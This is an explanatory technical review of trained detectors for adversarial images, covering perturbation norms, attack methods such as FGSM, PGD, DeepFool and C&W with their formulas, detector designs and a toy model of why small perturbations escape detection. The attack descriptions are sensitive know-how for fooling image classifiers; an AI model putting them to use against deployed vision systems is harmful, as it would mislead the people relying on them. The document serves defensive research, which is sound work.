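# Training a binary classifier to detect adversarial images, and its limits when perturbations are small or the attack is unknown

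## Adversarial images, perturbation caps and the idea of a trained detector

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label such as "panda" or "truck", gets the label wrong. The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation, and people usually can't see it. One proposed defence is to add a trained detector, a second classifier that labels each image as clean or adversarial. The first classifier is then called the protected classifier, and the system can refuse any image the detector flags. The detector is trained on untouched images together with adversarial copies of them.

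Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a set of photographs so slightly that the change was hard to see, and the classifier AlexNet then labelled every one of them "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. When they added so much of it to MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for the classifier under attack, reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks the team had trained separately, a property researchers call transferability. Researchers are still looking for an explanation of adversarial examples, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*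 (2026) defines in nearly the same terms.

### Measuring a perturbation

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Subtracting the clean image's list from the adversarial one gives the perturbation, and a norm measures its size as a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. L0 counts how many pixels changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, however many others changed.

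The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can give very different sizes for the same change to an image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 0.031 gives an L∞ of 0.031, an L0 of 1,024 pixels and an L2 of about 1.72. Turning a single black pixel white instead gives an L∞ of 1, an L0 of 1 pixel and an L2 of about 1.73. The L2 values are almost equal, although the two perturbations look very different. Carlini and Wagner accept that no norm perfectly measures what people notice, and use all three because earlier work did.

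A perturbation cap, written ε, is the largest perturbation that an attack may use. Its value is meaningful only if the norm and pixel scale are given. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level, but many experimenters divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1. On that scale, an L∞ cap of 8 grey levels is 8/255, or about 0.031, a cap of 16 is about 0.063, and the smallest change an image file can store, one grey level, is about 0.004. L2 caps are also divided by 255, but L0 caps are the same on both scales because they are counts.

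Some networks rescale their inputs again, so ε values from different papers may not be directly comparable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use an ε of 0.007 in their best-known demonstration. On a 0-to-1 scale that would be nearly two grey levels, but they explain that it equals one grey level after the network's own conversion. L2 values can also differ between papers because some authors average the squared differences over the pixels before taking the root. Szegedy and colleagues do this, so their distortion of 0.06 on a 784-pixel MNIST digit is a straight-line distance of about 1.7.

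Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments at 16 grey levels or below because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. Attacks can succeed with much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a classifier for large photographs, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. An attack computes with fractions, but an image file stores whole grey levels, so rounding can undo part of a perturbation this small. Carlini and Wagner therefore had to add a repair step that adjusts one pixel value at a time.

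### How the attacks work

Most attacks start from the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how fast. An attacker with a copy of the network uses this gradient to adjust the image, much as training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights.

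The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It keeps only the sign of the gradient at each value and moves every value by ε in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, J the loss and θ the network's weights. They explain why such a small step has such a large effect by considering a unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n. The cap stays the same as images get larger, but n grows (it is 268,203 for Inception v3), so many changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output.

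Iterated versions take many small steps. Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) moves each value by one grey level at a time, recomputes the gradient, and clips the image after every step so that no value differs from the clean one by more than ε. With a cap of 8, their rule gives ten steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) popularised a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adds a random starting point inside the cap. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured, without proof, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark for testing defences.

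*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of the same name that moves an image toward the nearest boundary between two labels. If the boundary were flat, the shortest path across would be perpendicular to it, and a formula would give its length. Real boundaries curve, so the attack makes a flat approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary in that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. DeepFool's perturbations were about five times smaller in L2 than those of FGSM, and more than ten times smaller on large photographs, even though FGSM was set to the smallest ε that fooled the classifier on 90% of images.

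The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a small number of pixels. The attack, described by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, computes a map that scores pixels by how much changing them would raise the model's output for the attacker's chosen label and lower it for all the others. It alters the best-scoring pair, recomputes the map, and repeats until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of pixels. On MNIST it succeeded 97% of the time and altered 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

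The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) treats the whole matter as a minimisation problem:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

The first term is the size of the perturbation δ. The second is a penalty that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. A large c makes it easier for the attack to succeed but makes the perturbation larger than necessary, so the attack searches for the smallest c that still works. The confidence setting κ makes the attack continue past the decision boundary until the wrong label's score is highest by a margin, which requires a larger perturbation.

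For detector builders, the important difference among these methods is what determines the size of the perturbation. FGSM changes each value by the full ε, even if half that change would have fooled the classifier, except where the value is already at the black or white end of the scale or has a zero gradient. BIM and PGD can change some values by less than the limit, but they continue after the label has flipped, and Kurakin and colleagues chose their step count so that the image could reach the edge of the cap. DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest perturbation that works. They have no cap, so the size varies from image to image, and papers report an average distance instead of an ε. JSMA is mostly like them because it stops on success, though its pixel limit is a kind of cap. An experimenter who wants weaker PGD images can lower ε, but the size of a DeepFool perturbation depends on the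 protected classifier's decision boundaries.

A larger cap does not always make an attack much more effective. Kurakin and colleagues tested the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark collection. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest caps, then barely improved until the cap ε reached 32 grey levels. At caps below 48, the iterated method fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did, and with finer perturbations.

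### From correct labels to rejection

The natural response is to make the classifier label adversarial images correctly. Adversarial training attempts this by adding such images, with their true labels, to the training set. Mądry and colleagues formulated the aim as two nested optimisations. The inner one finds the perturbation within the cap that most increases the loss on each image, and the outer one adjusts the weights to keep that loss low. Their best networks of 2017 kept 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, where good classifiers reached about 95% on clean images. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, was less effective. It appeared to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks succeeded against it every time.

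Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, say these failures led researchers to turn to detection. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to flag a picture of a truck as adversarial, without identifying the truck. It can also leave the protected classifier unchanged. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, froze their classifier's weights and trained only a small added network, which outputs the probability that the input is adversarial.

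What happens to a flagged image depends on the system. Metzen and colleagues had semi-autonomous machines in mind, where a flag could switch off autonomous operation and call a human, with a warning that someone may be manipulating the inputs. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) count a defence as correct on an adversarial image if it either rejects the image or labels it correctly, but they count rejecting a clean image as a mistake. This seems the right way to score, because otherwise a defence could get a perfect score by rejecting every image.

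### Scoring the detector and describing the attacker

A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. If a detector is tested on 1,000 images of each kind and flags 900 of the adversarial ones and 50 of the clean ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. Its accuracy, the share of all 2,000 images it classifies correctly, is 92.5%.

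These figures depend on a threshold. The detector gives each image a score and flags those that score above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more adversarial images but also flags more clean ones. The AUC (area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image above a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Because the AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use, a detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at an acceptable false positive rate.

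A detector's true positive rate also depends on which images the test counts as adversarial. Kurakin and colleagues use "adversarial images" for everything their methods produce, while noting that none of the methods is guaranteed to fool the classifier. A true positive rate computed on such a set also counts detections of images that didn't fool the classifier.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An unaware attacker targets the protected classifier without knowing that a detector exists, while an informed attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both. Metzen and colleagues call these static and dynamic adversaries. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper calls the unaware attacker "zero-knowledge" and divides informed attackers into perfect-knowledge attackers, who have the detector's weights, and limited-knowledge attackers, who know only how the defender trained it. Meng and Chen's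 "blackbox" attacker has full knowledge of the protected classifier and lacks only the defence's parameters, whereas Kurakin and colleagues use "black box" for an attacker with no access to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner treat the unaware attacker, which is the easiest to defend against, as a minimum test, because a detector that fails against it will also fail against the others.

### The two objections of 2017

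Metzen and colleagues reported that their detector worked surprisingly well, and that a detector trained on one attack generalised to "similar and weaker adversaries". Meng and Chen, discussing the same results, said the detector performed well when the training and test images came from the same attack process and the perturbation was large enough, but generalised poorly to other attacks and to other settings of the same attack.

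They objected that a detector trained on slightly perturbed images had a high false positive rate, because it mistook many clean images for adversarial ones. A detector trained on heavily perturbed images avoided this but missed slight perturbations. The builder therefore has to choose a perturbation cap for training, accepting more false positives if the cap is low or missed slight perturbations if it is high.

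The objection about unseen attacks is more basic. To train such a detector, the defender must model the attacker, either by collecting adversarial images or by knowing the process that makes them. Meng and Chen thought a detector built this way was unlikely to work on images from a different process. They were proposing a rival, MagNet, which trains only on clean images, but they based the criticism on Metzen and colleagues' published results. The two papers contradict each other less than they first appear to, since Metzen and colleagues claimed only that their detectors generalize to "similar and weaker" attacks. Neither paper settles how similar an attack has to be, or how weak it can get before the detector misses it. More training images at smaller caps might help with weak attacks, but a defender cannot collect images from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

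## Building the training set and choosing what the detector sees

To build a detector, one first trains the protected classifier on clean images and then freezes its weights. Attacks compute their perturbations from the classifier's gradients, so if the weights changed afterwards, the adversarial images collected for training would have been made for a different network. For CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues used a ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections between its layers. They trained it on 45,000 images, used another 5,000 to choose the best version, and measured 91.3% accuracy on clean test images.

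The next step is to attack every training image. Each clean image gets the label 0 and its adversarial copy the label 1, so 45,000 images become a balanced set of 90,000. Both halves show the same objects, so the detector can lower its error only by picking up the perturbation or something the perturbation causes.

For each image x the detector outputs p(x), a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the estimated probability that x is adversarial. Training adjusts the detector's weights to minimise the cross-entropy:

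$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\left(1-p(x_i)\right)+\log p(x_i^{\text{adv}})\right]$$

Here N is the number of clean images and the logarithms are natural. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every image has a loss of about 0.69. For a clean image, an output of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the sum and an output of 0.01 adds 0.01. Compared with an output of 0.5, a confident mistake therefore raises the sum far more than a confident correct answer lowers it.

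The proportion of adversarial images in the training set affects what the detector's output means. If the set is half adversarial, and images like x are three times as common among the adversarial images as among the clean ones, the output for x that minimises the loss is 0.75. This is the true probability that x is adversarial only if half of all incoming images are adversarial, which is unlikely in practice, so the builder has to set the detection threshold separately.

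Metzen and colleagues ran this minimisation for 20 passes through the data with Adam, a standard optimiser. The training method has changed little since. Ben Hmida and Khan's *NeuroTrace* (2026) also uses cross-entropy and Adam, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still trains a separate detector for each attack in its standard test.

### What goes into the set

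The plain recipe labels every perturbed image 1, including harmless ones that the classifier still gets right. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, left these failed attacks out. They attacked only the CIFAR-10 test images that their classifier labelled correctly, then paired each successful attack with its clean original, which gave them about 8,000 pairs. Using test images may also help because a network may respond differently to images it was trained on, and a detector that reads those responses will have to work on new images.

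Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, chose at random whether to include each of 10,000 images clean or attack it, instead of pairing clean and adversarial versions. When they attacked an image, they raised the distortion gradually until the classifier made a mistake. This makes the detector's job harder than a fixed cap on distortion does, because no image is perturbed more than the attack needs. If the attack failed even at the largest distortion, they added the clean image to the set with the label 0.

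The builder also has to split the data into training and test sets by original image. Otherwise a clean photograph could end up in one set and its adversarial copy in the other, and the test would no longer measure performance on new pictures. Ben Hmida and Khan split their data this way, training on 800 clean and 800 adversarial CIFAR-10 examples for each attack and testing on 200 of each. Every accuracy and AUC was above 96%. However, their perturbation cap was as high as 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, which they call relatively strong. That is about 76 grey levels, nearly ten times the common cap of 8, so these scores are little evidence of how well the detector would catch perturbations that people can't see.

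### Three designs from 2017

The simplest design is a separate network that receives the same pixels as the classifier. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained such networks on clean images and on copies altered with FGSM and a close variant that targets a chosen label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the protected classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, then the share of clean and adversarial images that the detector classified correctly.

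| Dataset | Classifier, clean | Classifier, adversarial | Detector, clean | Detector, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 15% | 99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 94% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

On SVHN, the classifier still labelled a quarter of the attacked images correctly, and the detector flagged those too, so it was evidently responding to traces of the attack rather than to the classifier's mistakes. Gong and colleagues also noticed that the detector's accuracy on adversarial images was always near 100% or near zero. That would make sense if the detector depends on one regular pattern that it either finds or misses. FGSM leaves such a pattern because it changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε.

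A second design adds a class to the protected classifier. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, adopted it after trying a statistical test that compares a group of images with the training data. The test needed about 50 FGSM images, or 100 from JSMA, to detect an attack on MNIST reliably, and it couldn't identify which images in the group were adversarial. They therefore trained an ordinary digit classifier, attacked it, and trained a new network with eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one for adversarial images. Two thirds of each training batch was clean and one third adversarial. The loss is again cross-entropy, over eleven classes instead of two.

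Grosse and colleagues then attacked the new network directly. The network put between 99.8% and 100% of FGSM images in the adversarial class when ε was at least 0.2, or 51 grey levels. It put 83.76% of JSMA images there, and nearly all the rest fooled it. The design also lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. About one clean digit in 200 was classified as adversarial.

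This second design gives up one advantage of detection, which is leaving the classifier unchanged. Retraining changes the decision boundaries, so the adversarial images in the training set were attacks on the old network, while a real attacker would target the new one. The results above suggest that this mattered little for FGSM at large caps, but they don't show whether it explains some of the JSMA images that went undetected.

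Metzen and colleagues attached a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's inner layers. Its input is the layer's feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image the classifier has found particular patterns, rather than the pixels themselves. They trained a separate detector for each attack, with L∞ caps of 1 to 4 grey levels for FGSM and BIM. They tested each detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%.

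A repeat of the experiment used larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and the protected classifier was VGG16, an older and simpler convolutional network. Detection accuracy was 85% or more, except against one weak setting of an iterative attack, where the detector did no better than guessing. The test set had only 500 photographs and their adversarial copies, so chance alone could move a figure of 85% by about two points either way.

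Gong and colleagues' 99% is higher than these figures, but the tests were not equally hard. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where they report the perturbation cap, Gong and colleagues trained the detector at an ε of 0.03, about 8 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is twice the largest L∞ cap that Metzen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Metzen and colleagues also included DeepFool, which makes minimal perturbations. The 2017 results therefore don't show whether pixels or inner features are the better input.

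### Why the best layer depends on the attack

Metzen and colleagues tried attaching their detector at several depths of the CIFAR-10 classifier. For each attack with a capped perturbation size, they used the smallest ε that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. A middle layer worked best for FGSM and BIM. By that depth the network has combined pixels into more abstract features, but its feature maps still have the full resolution of the image. Later layers shrink the maps and lose fine detail spread across the image. For DeepFool, the last attachment point worked best.

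Metzen and colleagues report the DeepFool exception without explaining it, but the way the attacks work suggests a reason. FGSM and BIM put a fine pattern over most of the image, and a detector with full-resolution maps can find that pattern directly. DeepFool's pattern is much fainter, but it reliably pushes the image just across the boundary between two labels. The signs of that should be clearest in the late layers, just before the network outputs a label. Metzen and colleagues similarly propose that detection works because a detector can recognise inputs that have moved away from ordinary images towards a nearby class boundary.

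Harder and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They applied a Fourier transform to the image and to the classifier's feature maps, rewriting each grid of numbers as a sum of waves from broad to fine. They then used the strengths of the waves to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of its inputs. For DeepFool, the AUC was 62% with the image and the first layer, passed 70% only about halfway through the network, and reached 95% at the last layers. For BIM, with a cap of 0.03, it started at 97.5% and stayed above that in later layers.

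The early layers supply up to 147,456 numbers per image, against 9,216 at the end, and with fewer than 13,000 training images a classifier can easily overfit. But the number of inputs can't be the main reason the DeepFool detector did poorly on those layers, because the BIM detectors had just as many inputs and did well. C&W, which also looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation, behaved much like DeepFool.

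*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) bases a detector on how the internal representation changes from each layer to the next, on the view that an attack's effect is concentrated in a few large jumps. If that is right, the best place to attach the detector is just after the jump, and that place will depend on both the network and the attack. On ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues attached every detector after VGG16's fourth pooling layer, which is fairly deep, and this placement worked for both FGSM and DeepFool.

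### Pixels, inner features or the outputs of two models

The main argument for pixels is practical. Gong and colleagues point out that a pixel detector can run as a preprocessing step, without assuming anything about the model behind it or changing the system. It also suits an outside company that has no access to the classifier's inner layers. *FeatureLens* (2025) similarly describes methods that examine the image as more general and easier to interpret, and methods that use the classifier's internal responses as more accurate. A pixel detector still depends partly on the classifier, because its adversarial training images came from attacks on a particular network.

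Harder and colleagues compared the two kinds of input on the same CIFAR-10 image pairs. One detector used the strengths of the waves in the image, and the other used the phases, or positions, of the waves in several inner layers. The table shows the AUC of each.

| Attack | Image | Inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| DeepFool | 60.6% | 92.2% |
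| C&W | 56.1% | 93.3% |

Inner features add very little when detecting attacks that work up to a fixed cap, but for attacks that minimise the perturbation, they improve detection from little better than guessing to a usable signal. This is the best evidence here for inner features, but the image detector was only a logistic regression on wave strengths. A deep network trained on the pixels might find signs of DeepFool that such a simple model can't.

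Collecting inner features can take a lot of time and storage. Metzen and colleagues' small network reuses numbers that the classifier computes anyway, but Ben Hmida and Khan build a graph of which units are active and how they connect, then pass it to a second network designed for graphs. Extracting the graph takes 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, and storing it takes 0.5 to 2 megabytes, at least 160 times the size of the raw image.

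A detector can also compare the final outputs of two models instead of using pixels or inner layers. Monteiro and colleagues trained two classifiers with different architectures on the same task. The two should agree on clean images but disagree on adversarial ones, because an attack that follows the gradients of one should affect the other differently. For CIFAR-10, they trained a support vector machine, a standard binary classifier, on the ten class probabilities from a VGG16 together with the ten from a ResNet.

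When trained and tested on the same attack, this detector was right 91% to 93% of the time for FGSM, iterated FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The DeepFool result is notable because the training set contained the smallest distortions the attack could find. When Monteiro and colleagues plotted the raw CIFAR-10 pixels in two dimensions, DeepFool images and clean ones were thoroughly mixed, but they were separate in a plot of the joined outputs.

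The method requires running a second model on every image. A more serious weakness is that it depends on the two models failing differently. Adversarial images often transfer between networks, and if one fools both classifiers into giving the same wrong label, there is no disagreement to detect. Monteiro and colleagues attacked only one of the two models at a time, so their results don't show how well the detector would work against an attack on both together.

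*Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the protected model's predictions with those of an auxiliary model. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) looks for contradictions between models that do different jobs, such as detecting objects and tracing their outlines. It reports an AUC of 99.9% against the attackers it considered. A self-driving car may already run such models, which would reduce the extra computation. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the classifier fixed and trains a second network to judge whether the classifier's prediction is trustworthy.

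### Moving a detector to another network

A detector trained on a classifier's internal features works only with that classifier. When a company replaces the classifier, the new network's layers may have different sizes. Even when the sizes match, the individual activations don't represent the same features. The builder can train a new detector from scratch, but that discards what the old one learned.

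In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to keep part of the old detector. Their detector takes feature maps from four depths of the classifier and condenses each into a list of 128 numbers. It links the four lists according to their similarity, passes information along the links, and computes a score from the result. The training loss is the cross-entropy given earlier plus two smaller terms. One keeps the detector's summary of a clean image close to that of a slightly cropped or mirrored copy and far from that of its adversarial copy. The other rewards larger differences among the four lists when the image is adversarial.

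When a new classifier replaces the old one, they freeze the part of the detector that links the lists and computes the score. They train only the steps that condense the new network's features, together with a small correction:

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\left(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\right)$$

The two v's are the lists that the new and old networks produce at depth i for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. The formula uses the old network's list for every image, so the old classifier must keep running alongside the new one.

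Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, with perturbations capped at 8 grey levels. Every attack targeted the classifier and the detector together, so the results aren't comparable with the 2017 accuracies above. Reusing the old detector unchanged gave an average AUC of 29.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to the mismatch between the networks' features, though an attack designed to lower the detector's score would also reduce the AUC. Training from scratch gave 84.0% and GraphRectify 87.7%. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, their accuracies were 66.5% and 70.8%.

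GraphRectify's advantage depends on having enough data. With 1% of the training images, its AUC was 76.4%, below the 78.9% of a detector trained from scratch, but with 5% or more its AUC was higher on average. The gain was largest when moving from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a compact network from a different family, where the AUC was 85.0% compared with 78.1%. Without the old network's lists, the transferred detector averaged only 81.9%, which is worse than training from scratch. The frozen part was therefore useful only with the old classifier still running, which requires a second forward pass for every image.

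The comparison may also overstate the benefit of transfer. On CIFAR-10, both methods had five short rounds of training on the new network, using at most 12,800 of the 42,000 available clean images in total, but the frozen part of GraphRectify had already had ten rounds on the old network. A detector trained from scratch for longer might catch up. Short training can't easily explain GraphRectify's much larger lead on SVHN (93.8% against 81.9%), where both methods had 30 rounds on the new network. For someone replacing a CIFAR-10 classifier with plenty of images available, a longer run from scratch would be worth trying before committing to keep two networks in service.

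## Why small perturbations are hard to learn

The claim that small perturbations are hard to detect may mean that the signal is too weak, or that the signal is there but training fails to find it. In the first case, the perturbation gets lost in the ordinary variation among clean images, so no detector could do well. A better network or training method can only help in the second case.

People also miss small perturbations. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers did poorly at the smallest perturbation caps, but recognised most altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. A system with a human operator therefore needs its detector most at caps of about 1 to 3 grey levels.

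### A toy model of the signal

A toy calculation on an idealised image helps to separate the two claims. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values, each of which can be predicted from its neighbours. The prediction error, called the residual, leaves out most of the picture's content. In the model, the residuals of a clean image are independent, bell-shaped noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 5 grey levels, and a perturbation δ adds to them. Researchers who study hidden messages in images use a similar model. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) describes a more realistic form of it, in which every pixel has its own noise level.

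Suppose the detector knows nothing about what the perturbation looks like. It can still add up the squared residuals and flag the image if the total is too high:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2$$

On clean images T averages nσ², or 76,800, with a standard deviation of σ²√(2n), or about 1,960. A false positive rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average, at about 80,020. The perturbation raises the average by the square of its L2 size, so the true positive rate is approximately

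$$\text{TPR} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2 - 1.645\,\sigma^2\sqrt{2n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2n\sigma^2 + 4\|\delta\|_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If a quarter of the values move by one grey level, up or down, the average total rises by 768. The detector then catches about 11% of the perturbed images, roughly double its false positive rate. If every value moves by one level, the total rises by 3,072, almost enough to reach the threshold, and the detector catches 47%. Moving every value by two levels adds 12,288, and the detector catches nearly all. Detection improves from poor to almost perfect over a narrow range of caps because the total depends on the square of the change.

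A very simple real detector showed a similarly steep rise in detection as perturbations grew. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) predicted each pixel of an MNIST digit from its eight neighbours and averaged the weighted errors. They flagged any image whose average exceeded the highest among 50,000 clean digits. Against PGD attacks on an ordinary classifier, the test caught no adversarial images at a perturbation cap of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, 53% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.15. The detector involves no training on adversarial images, so failed training can't explain the misses at 0.05. The statistic itself was too weak there, at least with a threshold strict enough to flag none of the clean digits.

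### How much a known pattern helps

Now suppose the detector knows the perturbation's exact pattern and only has to decide whether it is present. The best test is a matched filter, which multiplies each residual by the value the pattern has at that position and adds up the products:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i r_i, \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} - 1.645\right)$$

Noise is as likely to match the pattern's signs as to oppose them, so the products mostly cancel on a clean image but add up on a perturbed one. When a quarter of the values move by one level, the matched filter's average is 5.5 standard deviations higher on perturbed images than on clean ones, while the average sum of squares is only 0.4 standard deviations higher. The table shows the toy model's detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%, including rates for a 224×224 image, a common size for ImageNet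 classifiers.

| Perturbation | Sum of squares, 32×32 | Matched filter, 32×32 | Sum of squares, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of values by ±1 | 11% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| All values by ±1 | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| All values by ±2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Larger images are much easier at the same cap. If every value moves by ε, the gap between the clean and perturbed averages, in standard deviations of the clean total, is

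$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

The gap grows with the square root of the number of values in the image, so it is proportional to the image's width. A 224×224 image is seven times as wide as a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, so with a perturbation of one grey level its gap is about 11 standard deviations instead of 1.6. Equal perturbation caps therefore don't make detection rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparable.

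The sum of squares would do worse on real photographs than in the model, because clean images differ in how noisy they are. Moving every value by one grey level raises the average squared residual from 25 to 26. A clean photograph with a noise level of 5.1 instead of 5 has about the same average, so the detector can't distinguish the two, even if the images are larger. The matched filter would also do worse than in the model, because an attack computes a new pattern for every image and the detector doesn't have access to it.

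A trained detector is between these extremes. It has never seen the exact perturbation, but it may have learnt what perturbations from a given attack tend to look like. Suppose it has narrowed the options to a million candidate patterns and flags an image if any of them fits. To keep the overall false positive rate at or below 5%, each test needs a threshold of about 5.3 standard deviations instead of 1.645. The detector would still catch almost 60% of the 32×32 images with a quarter of their values moved by one level, and nearly all of those with every value moved.

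This suggests, though the toy model can't prove it, that at small caps a detector depends on the regular pattern an attack leaves, because the size of the perturbation alone gives it too little to work with. Metzen and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2017. They wrote that an attack could in principle choose irregularly among many different perturbations, which would be hard to detect, and they took their detectors' success as evidence that the attacks they tested don't do this. If the inference is right, the two objections of 2017 are connected, because a detector that relies on one attack's pattern is likely to miss an attack that leaves a different one.

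*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) gives a small demonstration that a perturbation's pattern matters more for detection than its amplitude. The detector is a formula that measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and it needs no training. On one standard photograph of peppers, FGSM with a cap of 16 grey levels raised this measure at least fourfold, and PGD roughly doubled it. A smooth perturbation of the same amplitude changed it by less than 1%. Because the test used a single image and a large cap, it doesn't show how well the formula would work at 1 or 2 grey levels.

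### A signal that training did not find

The clearest case of a training failure is in Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. The iterated attack capped the L2 size of the perturbation, and the detector trained at the lowest cap, 400, still scored about 50%, no better than guessing, after 500 passes through the data. If the images were 224×224, the usual size for VGG16, that cap allows a typical change of about one grey level per value (400 divided by the square root of the 150,528 values).

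Metzen and colleagues then tested the detector they had trained on the same attack at a cap of 1,200, about three grey levels per value, on the images with a cap of 400. It was right 78% of the time, which is 28 points above chance and too large a gap to be luck, even with only 500 test photographs. The weaker perturbations therefore did leave a signal in the layer that the detector takes as input. Metzen and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was in the optimisation, and suggested that it got stuck in a poor local optimum or on a plateau.

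Training might plateau because a detector at chance accuracy can lower its loss only once some of its filters respond to the perturbation. Even a badly tuned filter responds a little to a strong perturbation, and the gradient can improve it from there. But its response to a weak perturbation is tiny compared with the variation between photographs, so the early gradients point in nearly random directions. This explanation is plausible, but Metzen and colleagues didn't test it.

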